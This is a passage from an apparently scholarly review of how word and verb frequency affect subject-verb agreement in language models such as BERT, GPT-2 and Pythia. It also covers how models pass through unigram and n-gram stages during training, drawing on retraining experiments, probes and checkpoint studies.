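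Verb frequency had a much larger effect. BERT got only 2.2% of the nonce sentences wrong when the correct form was at least 16 times as frequent as the competing form, but 62.5% wrong, worse than chance, when the competing form was at least 16 times as frequent as the correct one. The worst verb form was "longs", with 98.5% errors, while "long" had none. "Long" occurs 490 times as often as "longs" in the training text, mostly because it is also an adjective. The counts cover every use of a spelling, so nouns and adjectives that look like verbs add to the imbalance, as with "combat", which is 102 times as frequent as "combats".

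A form that is much more frequent than its competitor is usually also frequent in absolute terms, so these figures can't separate two possible causes. BERT may do badly on "combats" because that form is rare in its training data, or because "combat" is so common there.

### Removing 60 verbs and putting them back

To separate these causes, Wei and colleagues chose 60 transitive verbs, such as "announce", "prefer" and "translate", whose singular and plural forms each occur at least 10,000 times in the Wikipedia text. They deleted every sentence containing any of these verbs, put back a chosen number of sentences for each verb form, and trained a new BERT on each version of the text. Every version used the same verbs, so the verbs' meaning and spelling could not explain any difference between the models. The versions also differed by less than 1% in total size. Overall accuracy at filling in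 hidden words was 59.91% for the model that got one example of each verb form and 59.96% for the model that got 10,000.

In the experiment on absolute frequency, the two forms of each verb occurred equally often. Nine models were trained on between 1 and 10,000 examples of each form. The table gives error rates on nonce sentences for six of them.

| Examples of each form in training | Error, noun-verb pair seen (%) | Error, pair unseen (%) |
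|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| 30 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

With one example, the models performed near chance. The 63.4% comes from only 672 sentences, made from at most a dozen noun-verb pairs in 56 sentence frames. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 examples, and Wei and Garrette estimate that BERT needs about 100. One example can be enough in principle, since anyone who reads "All of the dogs dax" can tell that "dax" is a plural verb.

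The two error columns are nearly the same from ten examples upwards. Once verb frequency is fixed, whether BERT has seen a given noun with a given verb hardly affects its error rate. This is better evidence against the idea that BERT memorizes noun-verb pairs than the earlier comparison of seen and unseen pairs, which did not control for verb frequency.

The experiment on relative frequency fixed the frequency of one form of each verb and varied the other. Wei and colleagues split the 60 verbs into two groups of 30. In one group, the plural forms stayed at 100 examples each while the singular forms ranged from 1 to 10,000, and in the other group the roles were reversed. Without this split, the more frequent forms at each setting would have been all singular or all plural, so a bias towards singular verbs, for example, would have looked like a frequency effect. They then repeated the procedure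 with the fixed form at 1,000 examples.

With the fixed form at 100 examples, the ratio between the two forms ranged from 1:100 to 100:1. As the competing form became more frequent, BERT made more errors on the fixed form and fewer on the competing form. Since the number of examples of the fixed form stayed the same, this shows that an imbalance between the two forms causes agreement errors, apart from any effect of rarity.

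Such imbalances are common. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) lists counts for 16 verbs in the Pile, a large collection of English text used to train many models. The plural form is more frequent than the singular for every verb except "be", and "understand" occurs 22 times as often as "understands".

### What the probes found

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a word, here whether it is singular or plural, from a network's internal representation of that word. If it succeeds on words and sentences outside its training data, the representation contains that information. Wei and colleagues used two probes to measure the noise in the noisy rule-follower hypothesis.

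The subject probe used BERT's final representation at the position of the hidden verb to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. In the nonce sentences, only the subject indicates the verb's number, so the probe can succeed only if BERT has identified the subject and encoded its number. The verb probe predicted the number of a visible verb from BERT's representation of it, with the subject hidden. It was tested on the 60 verbs whose frequencies had changed, after training on other verbs.

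Suppose, with invented figures, that BERT misjudges the subject in 10% of sentences and the verb's number in 15%. If it otherwise followed the agreement rule, it would make agreement errors in at most 25% of sentences, because every error would require at least one wrong label. A much higher error rate would mean that wrong labels were not the only cause.

The prediction held for absolute frequency. The subject probe's error rate did not change with verb frequency, because the subjects were the same. The verb probe made many errors on verbs with few examples and fewer on verbs with more. Combined, the two error rates came close to BERT's actual rate of agreement errors. This suggests that BERT has learned the agreement rule but gets rare verbs wrong because it has not learned which of their forms is singular.

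The prediction failed for relative frequency. When the competing verb form was much more frequent, BERT's agreement errors rose steeply, but the verb probe did no worse. BERT chose the other form even though its representation of the verb contained the right grammatical number. Wei and colleagues still considered the noisy rule-follower the best of their three hypotheses, but they say it doesn't explain this effect, which looks to them more like learning about individual words.

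A probe shows that a representation contains some information, but not that the network uses it. The verb probe also used representations of verbs that were in the input, whereas BERT has to predict the verb in the agreement test. The output layer, which turns the network's final representation into word probabilities, could have a general bias towards frequent words. This bias would favour "combat" over "combats" without changing how the network represents either one, so the verb probe could not have detected it.

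### Is the rule overridden or absent?

Wei and colleagues left open two explanations for BERT's errors on verbs with one form much more frequent than the other. BERT may have learned the agreement rule, but a preference for the more frequent form may override it, or BERT may not have learned the rule for these verbs.

In their results for single verbs, BERT chose "combat" after 99.8% of plural subjects and 79.6% of singular ones. The sentence frames were the same in both cases, so the 20-point difference must come from the subject. For this verb, the subject's number affected BERT's choice, but usually not enough to make it choose "combats" when that was correct. For "long", the subject's number made almost no difference (100% against 98.5%), which fits either explanation.

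The sum of log-odds used for the cabinet sentence shows how frequency could override agreement. A form that is 102 times as frequent as its competitor starts with an advantage of ln 102, or about 4.6, and the evidence from the subject has to exceed that for the rarer form to win. A form twice as frequent starts with an advantage of only 0.7. If BERT combined the evidence this way, it would get balanced verbs right and fail on lopsided ones, even if it tracked the subject equally well in both cases. Wei and Garrette come close to this view when they conclude, in their plain-language summary, that BERT doesn't treat agreement as a rule it must follow. But if agreement is one weight among several, the difference between an overridden rule and an absent one is a matter of degree. To find out whether frequency is overriding agreement, someone would have to remove the frequency preference from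 a trained network and check whether it then chooses the correct form.

### How much the surrounding words matter

The nonce sentences in this experiment changed only the subject and the verb. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) replaced every content word, using the sentence types of Marvin and Linzen and 10,000 sentences in each set. Without an attractor, BERT still did well on most types. With one attractor, as in "The gift in the origins reflects", its accuracy fell close to chance. They then replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject made little difference, but replacing the verb or words near it could lower accuracy a lot, even when the nearby words belonged to a different clause.

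This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found no steady rise in errors with more attractors (15.2% with one, 22.3% with two, 16.8% with three and 13.0% with four). But they put both singular and plural subjects into every frame, so about half of the supposed attractors were harmless. For example, "chaperones" in "the ___ of chaperones" misleads only if the subject is singular. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau always gave the intervening noun the opposite number to the subject. Their result narrows the claim that BERT has the rule, because BERT finds the subject reliably when the words around the verb are familiar but much less reliably when they are not.

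### Why noun frequency seems not to matter

A year before the BERT experiment, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*. They tested between 704 and 916 nouns per model in BERT, GPT-2 XL and Transformer-XL, a transformer trained on 103 million Wikipedia tokens. They placed each noun in ten kinds of sentence, six testing subject-verb agreement and four testing reflexive pronouns ("himself" or "themselves"), with 500 random sentences of each kind. The score was the difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions.

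Nouns that scored well on one kind of sentence tended to score well on others, and often in other models too, so the differences between nouns were not random. But frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation, even though the most frequent nouns occurred over 10,000 times as often as the rarest.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Wei and colleagues also compared the 200 nouns in their test, which ranged in frequency from about 100 to more than 100,000, and found no advantage for frequent nouns. The same BERT, tested on the same sentences, was sensitive to verb frequency but not noun frequency.

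The roles of the two words in the test help to explain this. The noun is part of the given text and is the same in both versions of a sentence, so its own probability cancels out. The verb is what the model has to choose, and a preference for one of its forms affects the choice directly. The scoring by Yu and colleagues would also have hidden such a preference. Their score for a noun averages the two differences

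log P("The horse walks") − log P("The horse walk")

log P("The horses walk") − log P("The horses walks")

If a model gives "walk" an extra log-probability of b because the word is frequent, the first difference falls by b, the second rises by b, and the average stays the same. Even for singular and plural nouns taken separately, the bias is about equal for every noun, because each is paired with hundreds of random verbs. The result for nouns is therefore not evidence against an effect of relative verb frequency.

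The analysis is also weak evidence about very rare words, because its rarest nouns occurred around 100 times, and for verbs most of the learning is over by then. To test rarer words, Yu and colleagues gave BERT and GPT-2 two invented nouns, "wug" (singular) and "wuz" (plural), and trained the finished models on five sentences containing one of them. After sentences such as "The wuz are" followed by an adjective, the models handled the new nouns about as well as real ones, though five sentences with an ordinary present-tense verb helped less. This seems far quicker than the 10 to 100 examples BERT needed for a verb, but five sentences in a row, with nothing else to learn, are much more concentrated training than five sentences scattered through billions of words.

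Yu and colleagues call the outcome a paradox. If five examples are enough, frequent nouns should all be learned well, but many are not. They rejected the explanation that models forget what they learned earlier in training, because forgetting should hurt rare nouns most.

### Verbs the model itself finds likely

Newman and colleagues found that models do worst on verbs they give low probability in a sentence. That probability is close to verb frequency but not the same. Accuracy dropped by up to 40% on such verbs. When BERT filled the gap in sentences with object relative clauses, 91% of the probability it gave to the tested verbs fell on correct forms. For the most likely verbs, those in the top 60% of its probability, the share was 97%.

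Wei and colleagues also found that their BERT made more errors where it was less confident, but neither study distinguished verbs that were unlikely because they were rare from verbs that were unlikely because they didn't suit the sentence. Even when a verb is likely in its context, one of its forms can be much more common than the other. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT preferred the wrong "like" to "likes", yet it preferred the correct "meets", "encounters", "sees" and "faces" to their plural forms. "Like" is also a very common preposition, so its frequency may explain the error, as with "long". *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes the bias towards the more frequent form as a problem with infrequent verbs. But if frequency explains the "like" error, common verbs have the problem too.

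### Left-to-right and later models

Unlike BERT, most current models predict each word only from the words before it. Newman and colleagues also tested one such model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, it scored 0.96 on the few verbs usually tested and 0.76 when over a thousand verbs counted equally. The intervening phrase rules out the "officer experience" ambiguity, so the drop is probably real. One version of BERT scored 0.93 and 0.83 in the same comparison.

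Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Pythia-70M, a left-to-right model with 70 million parameters. They compared the two forms of 367 verbs, leaving out words that are mostly nouns. The model often preferred the wrong form of low-probability verbs, but never of likely ones. After "The dogs that the cat sees", it gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Frequency alone can't explain this example, because the attractor "cat" also favours "shoots". The model seldom generates verbs with such low probabilities, so errors like this are rare in practice.

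*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 small BERT-type and GPT-type models on rare words from their own training text. Its agreement test covers subjects and verbs, reflexive pronouns, and determiners such as "this" and "these". Accuracy rose with word frequency in models trained on 10 million words (average rank correlation 0.90), but the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant in models trained on 100 million. The rare word in the paper's examples is the noun, so this result may also help explain why Yu and colleagues saw no effect in models trained on 100 million words or more. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) reports that rare words also do little harm to agreement in recent models with billions of parameters.

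All four studies tested models that were already trained and did not change the verb counts in the training text, so none of them repeats the BERT experiment. But the method has also been used to study other rules of grammar. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) added an invented verb to the training text, always in active sentences. The more often the verb appeared, the less acceptable the models rated its passive. Those models were never trained on the verb's passive, whereas BERT preferred the more frequent form of a verb even when the other form had appeared 100 or 1,000 times in its training text.

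## How models pass through word and n-gram frequencies during training

Most agreement experiments test finished models, but word frequency has its greatest influence in the first few hundred or few thousand training steps, when it affects the prediction of every word, not only verbs. A step is one update of the network's weights, made after each batch of text. To study this period, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in training, and compare their predictions with those of simple counting models.

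### First word frequency, then the previous word

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four networks from scratch on about 850 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. An LSTM and a GPT-2-type transformer predicted each word from the words before it, while a two-way LSTM and a BERT-type transformer also used the words after it. At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen measured the average surprisal of 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary.

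An untrained network gives every token about the same probability, which here was roughly one in 30,000, or a surprisal of 14.9 bits. Early in training, the surprisal of many words moved towards the value predicted by their frequency alone. For "lollipop", which is rarer than one token in 30,000, this made the prediction worse than chance. The networks learned how common "lollipop" is before they learned where it is likely to occur.

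Chang and Bergen then compared the networks' full predictions with those of a unigram and a bigram model on 16,000 held-out sequences. They measured the difference with Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra surprisal from using one set of probabilities when the words actually follow another. In all four networks, the divergence from the unigram model fell and then rose. The divergence from the bigram model fell for longer before it also rose.

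Any network that improves will at first look more like a unigram model, because frequent words are often the correct prediction. The later rises are important because they show that these networks came closer to the word frequencies than a good language model should, and then had to move away.

The previous word naturally has a strong influence in an LSTM because it is the most recent input. The transformers had no built-in preference for it, since they started with random information about word positions. Chang and Bergen therefore suggest that the order comes from the prediction task rather than the network's design.

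Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed five training runs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model, each with different starting weights and text order. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first", and 71.1% contained it at least twice. By step 10,000, the models could complete "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life".

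These percentages overstate how extreme the models' probabilities were, because Chang and colleagues generated the text at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates differences in probability. At that temperature, a word with twice the probability of another comes out about ten times as often (2 to the power of 1/0.3).

The models' surprisals on a million held-out tokens, which don't depend on this setting, show the same progression. They were most similar to a unigram model's at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order. The five models were most similar to each other almost exactly when they matched word frequency. After that, they were least similar as they approached the 5-gram stage.

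Word frequency explained 76% of the variation in when the models learned a token, but only 27% of the variation in its final surprisal, which measures how poorly they predicted it. Adding 5-gram probability explained another 33% of the variation in final surprisal, but almost none of the variation in learning time.

### Testing models on text with no grammar

A model that has learned only word frequencies can still correlate highly with bigram probabilities, because those probabilities already contain word frequency. In the cabinet example, the log-probability of "is" after "cabinet" is the sum of a term for the overall frequency of "is" and a word-pair term for what "cabinet" adds. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes recover a word's overall frequency from a model's internal states more accurately than any other n-gram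 statistic, and they do much worse on the word-pair term alone.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) used a more direct test in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated text from a unigram model, which matches real text only in its word frequencies, and from a bigram model, which also matches the frequencies of adjacent word pairs. Then they measured the average surprisal of this text for training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A model that uses only word frequencies should predict the unigram text about as well as possible, while a model that assigns more probability to grammatical sentences should do worse.

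Surprisal on the unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The low point came earlier for the unigram text. So the models first became good at predicting text with no grammar, then lost some of that ability as they learned more about real text. Surprisal on the 3-gram and 4-gram text did not rise in this way, although it levelled off on the 3-gram text at about the same time.

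The second fall seems to have a different cause. In the 12-billion-parameter model's later checkpoints, surprisal decreased from the beginning to the end of each artificial text, as if the model were learning the text's statistics while processing it. Belrose and colleagues call this in-context learning. A late checkpoint can therefore do well on n-gram text without relying on n-grams in ordinary sentences.

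### Transformers, Mamba and RWKV on the same text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested whether other network types go through the same stages. They trained six transformers (160 million parameters), six Mamba models (130 million) and six RWKV models (169 million). Mamba and RWKV are newer designs that, like an LSTM, carry a memory forward instead of using a transformer's attention. All three types received the same web text in the same order, divided into the same tokens, so differences between them should come mainly from the architecture.

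Michaelov and colleagues added the Pythia models and two sizes of GPT-2, for a total of 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately. They tested the models on about 78,000 words in web sentences that were not in any model's training data. Each word was at least the fifth in its sentence, so a 5-gram model always had four words of context.

In every type of model, the correlation with 1-gram probabilities peaked first, followed by 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram probabilities in turn. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 newly trained models correlated with each other at 0.93 or more, even across architectures.

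Because common words also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, Michaelov and colleagues used a regression to separate the two influences:

log P(model) = a + b₁ × log P(unigram) + b₅ × log P(5-gram) + b₃ × similarity + error

The similarity term measures how close a word's meaning is to that of the preceding words by comparing the word's vector, a list of numbers derived from the contexts in which the word usually appears, with the average vector of the preceding words. Each coefficient shows how the model's probability changes with one variable while the other two stay the same. The variables were on a common scale, so the coefficients are comparable. The coefficients changed in three phases.

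| Phase | Word frequency | 5-gram probability | Similarity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply from about zero | Falls slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | May dip briefly, depending on the word vectors |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |

When the influence of word frequency was at its peak, the three variables explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. At 98%, a model's predictions still reflected little more than word frequencies. The share fell sharply in the second phase but stayed at or above 50%, even for the largest models. The results hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues used n-gram counts from a different collection of text or tested the regression on new words.

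The timing of the phases was less regular than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 went through them later than the smaller one. The models trained on half a million tokens per step generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which had two million per step, so the amount of text does not determine the timing either.

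The comparison of architectures covers only small models and roughly the first two billion tokens of training. It is good evidence that Mamba, RWKV and transformers begin in the same way, but they could still differ later, when they learn rarer patterns.

### Word frequency still counts late in training

The coefficient for word frequency decreased after the first phase but stayed above zero. The models still tend to give a higher probability to the more common of two words when both have the same 5-gram probability in a context. Michaelov and colleagues describe this as overweighting word frequency.

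The overweighting is relative to 5-gram probability, which is not necessarily the right prediction, since a good counting model also mixes in the frequencies of shorter sequences. A neural network that does something similar would show the same coefficient without predicting worse. The regression therefore shows that frequency has a separate influence, but not how often that influence causes an error.

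Late in training, smaller models correlate with 5-gram probabilities about as well as larger models do, but their correlation with unigrams and bigrams falls less. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use longer contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different bigrams, about 180 times the number of parameters in the smallest Pythia model. Most of these bigrams never occur, but a small network still has to compress its bigram statistics, and statistics for longer contexts take up much more space.

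A controlled experiment in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation. It trained transformers on artificial sequences, some in which the next symbol depended on one previous symbol and others in which it depended on three. A very small network (30 numbers per symbol) learned the first kind of pattern but not the second. Larger networks learned both, and needed less training to do so. A network that could learn the longer pattern also tended to fall back on bigrams when the training data contained too few examples of it.

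Slower learning alone probably doesn't explain the behaviour of small language models, since their coefficients had also begun to level off by the third phase. In Belrose and colleagues' test, larger models ended up better at predicting n-gram text. This is compatible with Michaelov and colleagues' results because the text in Belrose's test followed n-gram statistics, which larger models are better at detecting from context. Michaelov and colleagues used ordinary sentences, where a longer context usually gives better predictions than a short one.

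Models also match human reading best during the n-gram stage. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, compared the Pythia checkpoints with the eye movements of 470 people. In almost all cases, a model's surprisal predicted reading times best when it was most similar to an n-gram model's. For bigrams and trigrams, this happens around step 1,000. Earlier studies they review found that more powerful models give rare words lower surprisal than weaker models do, and underestimate how long people take to read those words.

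### Why training might favour this order

Word frequency and the previous word offer the largest early gains. In the *Wall Street Journal* figures, adding the word two positions back helped much less. But the size of the gains doesn't explain why a network learns word frequency and the effect of the previous word one after the other instead of together.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated what the first updates do to a simplified transformer. At the start, the network gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the probability 1/V. The first update changes the weight that links a word v to a possible next word w in proportion to

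P(v) × P(w | v) − P(v) / V

which is how often the pair really occurs minus how often it would occur if every next word were equally likely. With the invented counts for the cabinet sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second term is negligible. The update therefore pushes "is" after "cabinet" up about eight times as much as "are".

"Keys" can affect the verb only through the attention layers, which develop later. The weights that link the previous word to the next one grow roughly in proportion to t, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each update). The weights that determine what information attention passes on grow with t², and those that determine which words it selects grow with t⁴, so the network learns to select the subject last. While t is small, the attention weights are close to zero and the network averages all the earlier words, so "keys"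 counts no more than "to" or "the".

The proof covers very little of training. For the three-layer network that Im and colleagues used to check it, the stated limit works out to five steps at their lower learning rate. In practice, the predicted and actual weights agreed for much longer. At a learning rate ten times as high, their cosine similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data (1 would be a perfect match in direction). Pythia-1.4B also matched the predictions well early in training and drifted away later.

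In the theory, word pairs matter from the first update, so there is no separate word-frequency phase like the one the other studies found. One likely reason is that the simplified network has a separate weight for every pair of tokens. Real networks share weights between words, so the push towards predicting a frequent word such as "the" adds up across all contexts.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed a similar order in a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. The model learned bigrams in its first 900 steps, then common longer sequences until about step 6,500. Information about word positions became useful only in the second stage. Without that information, a network can identify the last word of "the keys to the cabinet", which it processes directly, but not the order of the earlier words.

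Belrose and colleagues offer a more general argument, which they present as intuition, not proof. They write a network's average loss as a sum of terms, one each for the statistics of single words, pairs, triples and so on. At the start of training, the later terms are much smaller, so adjusting the weights to fit them would reduce the loss very little.

These arguments concern how many words a pattern involves, not how far apart the words are. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a small BERT-type model on Wikipedia and tested it on artificial versions of the text that kept only relations among two words, three words or more. Performance on the simplest versions stopped improving after about 60 passes through the data, while performance on the more complex ones continued to improve. The two related words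 could be anywhere in the sequence, so on this definition the link between "keys" and "are" is as simple as the link between "cabinet" and "is". Agreement is complex because identifying the subject depends on other words such as "to".

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that networks may instead learn the most frequent patterns first, which happen to be the simple ones in real data. Retraining on altered data can help test this, as it did for BERT's verbs. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) uses this method on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Models with 163 million parameters first relied on how frequent the names were, then on their position in the question, and only then learned the comparison. Making the data's frequency distribution uniform weakened the reliance on name frequency. The training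 data therefore affects the early stages, but nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on the whole sequence from unigrams to 5-grams.

### From all words to "is" and "are"

The regressions predict the probability of single words, but agreement depends on the difference between the probabilities of two words, so these results don't show that n-grams determine at least half of a model's agreement choices.

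Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's log-probabilities vary across words with a standard deviation of 3 nats. If the regression explains 50% of the variance, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1 nats. In the cabinet example, word frequency and the previous word together favoured "is" by 2.08 nats, and a plural subject could outweigh them with 3.00 nats in favour of "are". The regression could easily leave an effect of that size unexplained. Even if it explained 98% of the variance, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of 0.42 nats, enough to decide a close choice.

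Verbs after attractors are also too rare to affect the total much. If they again make up one word in 500, and the subject shifts each verb's log-probability by 3 nats that n-grams do not predict, the average squared error rises by 9/500, or 0.018. The total variance is 9, so the share that the regression explains falls by only 0.2 percentage points. A model that always made the verb agree with the subject could therefore score almost the same as one that always made it agree with the previous word.

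*BLiMP* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, reports that a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens had lower overall accuracy than an LSTM and two transformers, and did poorly in every category of grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) breaks down the agreement results. The 5-gram model was only slightly behind the neural models when the subject was directly before the verb, but it scored far below chance when a distracting noun came between them.

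The stages still give a testable prediction about agreement. A model in the word-frequency stage should choose the more common verb form regardless of the subject, and a model in the bigram stage should choose the form that more often follows the previous word. Direct comparisons of the two verb forms at successive checkpoints show similar phases.

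## Agreement errors at successive stages of training

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, James Michaelov and Catherine Arnett tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of the Pythia models and found errors that fit the word-frequency and bigram stages. They disaggregated the results, scoring each combination of singular and plural nouns separately instead of averaging over all of them.

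### Six kinds of sentence

Most of the sentences come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and use 15 ordinary verbs. Some are simple, such as "The athlete knows", and others have a prepositional phrase before the verb, such as "The athlete near the bikes knows". Michaelov and Arnett added sentences with "is" and "are" that the psychologists Bock and Cutting wrote for a 1992 experiment on human speech, and made simple versions by cutting out the prepositional phrase.

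The subject is singular or plural, and the sentence has no second noun, a singular one, or a plural one, which gives six conditions. When there is a second noun, it comes directly before the verb.

The models have between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. The runs differ in starting weights and the order of the training text, so a pattern that appears in all ten is unlikely to be an accident of one run. At each checkpoint, Michaelov and Arnett compared the probabilities of the two verb forms, not of whole sentences.

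### From the more frequent verb to the nearest noun

Early in training, the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", so they were right on almost all singular subjects and wrong on almost all plural ones. With the other verbs, they gave the plural form the higher probability, choosing "know" over "knows" whatever the subject was. Word frequency can explain both results, because "is" is more common than "are" and "know" is about twelve times as common as "knows". A general preference for singular or plural verbs can't explain both.

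The preference was much weaker for "stimulate" over "stimulates", the pair with the smallest imbalance of the 15 verbs, at 2.2 to one. The ratio explains only part of this difference, since the models preferred "is" to "are" nearly every time, although "is" is only 2.5 times as common. "Is" also occurs about 2,900 times as often as "stimulates", so the models had far more opportunity to learn how common it is.

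Between about steps 128 and 512, or roughly 260 million to a billion tokens, the models began to choose the verb that agreed with the noun just before it. For "is" and "are", accuracy rose sharply on sentences like "The keys are" and "The keys to the cabinets are". It fell sharply on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is", which the models had been getting right only because they chose "is" everywhere. Accuracy did not rise sharply on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", where word frequency and the nearest noun both favour the wrong verb.

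The other verbs again showed the reverse. Accuracy rose on "The athlete knows" and "The athlete near the bike knows" but fell on "The athletes near the bike know". After this stage, accuracy improved in all conditions until the end of training.

The table shows the percentage scores that three simple, idealized rules would get on the longer sentences with "is" and "are". These scores are not measurements of the models.

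| Words before the verb | Always choose "is" | Match the noun before the verb | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The key to the cabinets | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If a model switched from the frequency rule to the nearest-noun rule, its accuracy would go from 0 to 100 percent in one condition and from 100 to 0 percent in another, leaving its average unchanged. If the two kinds of simple sentence also counted, the average would rise only from 50 to 67 percent. The averages Michaelov and Arnett measured are therefore uninformative about this period. They changed little or dropped slightly until steps 256 to 512, then rose, quickly in the larger models and more gradually in the smaller ones.

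The real curves are less regular than the idealized rules imply. For some verbs, such as "observe", the preferred form briefly switched around step 512. The smaller models were less stable overall, and the smallest began to improve later than the rest.

### The same reversal in GPT-2

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, had already observed an early preference for plural verbs. They trained 48 GPT-2-type models on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text and tested them every 100 steps, partly on the same BIG-bench sentences, to compare their progress with that of young children. Accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply from the start and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs dropped and then rose. They did not identify the cause of this preference, but the higher frequency of the plural forms is a likely reason.

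Their models overcame the preference only in simple sentences. When an object relative clause separated the subject from the verb, the models scored above chance on average, but not when the subject and the noun in the clause differed in number. The average was above chance because, when the two nouns matched, agreeing with the wrong noun still gave the right verb form. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored above 75% even when the nouns differed. A small model trained on little text can therefore remain at an intermediate stage that larger models get past.

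Curves that rise and fall also make it hard to say when a model has learned something. Evanson and colleagues defined acquisition as the step at which a model reached 90% of its final accuracy. By this measure, the models learned agreement in simple sentences late, after long-distance questions. The researchers suspected that noise makes tests with low final scores look as if the models had learned them early. The arithmetic supports this, because a model that ends at 55% needs only 49.5% to meet the criterion, and random guessing already achieves that.

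### A stricter score and a disagreement about timing

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models and one with a billion parameters on sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors". A model passed an item only if it chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject, with the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a model that always chooses the singular scores 0% rather than 50%.

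No model had reached 2% on agreement by step 512. By step 2,000, the median of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and the lowest score was 88.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came within about 1,500 steps of a 143,000-step training run.

A model that matched the verb to the noun before it would also score 0%, because that noun is the same in both sentences of a pair. The strict score alone therefore can't distinguish the frequency stage from the nearest-noun stage. However, Yao and colleagues also report that the models still preferred the singular verb in every case at steps 256 and 512, although half of the sentences had a plural noun before the verb. This conflicts with Michaelov and Arnett's finding that their models were already responding to that noun by step 512.

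Different test words may explain part of the disagreement, since Yao and colleagues used "was" and "has" as well as "is". The models could also have gone through the nearest-noun stage on these sentences between steps 512 and 1,000, when Pythia's developers saved no checkpoints.

In this test, median accuracy fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the final step, and the billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, although the components that carry out agreement were still changing. Yao and colleagues call the decline "somewhat mysterious". The billion-parameter model's remaining errors came in sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject, so some attraction persisted long after the nearest-noun stage.

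### Verbs whose singular form takes two tokens

Pythia's tokenizer represents some singular verbs, such as "admires", as two tokens, while the plural "admire" is a single token. Suppose that the two pieces are "adm" and "ires". The model's probability for the whole word is then a product:

P(admires | The athlete near the bike) = P(adm | The athlete near the bike) × P(ires | The athlete near the bike adm)

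At the start of training, every token has a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so a singular verb split into two tokens has a probability of about 1 in 2.5 billion. Its single-token plural is therefore about 50,000 times as likely, regardless of how common it is. Consistent with this, Michaelov and Arnett found that the preference for the plural appeared sooner with these verbs than with verbs whose singular and plural are both single tokens.

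Verbs split into two tokens went through the same later changes, but further into training, and accuracy on sentences like "The athletes near the bike admire" fell less. Michaelov and Arnett suggest this is because a model can match a single-token verb to the previous noun using only the token before the verb. To predict "ires" in "admires" from "bike", it has to use the last two tokens, as a trigram model does. Michaelov and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble bigram models first and trigram models later, so the changes should come later for two-token verbs.

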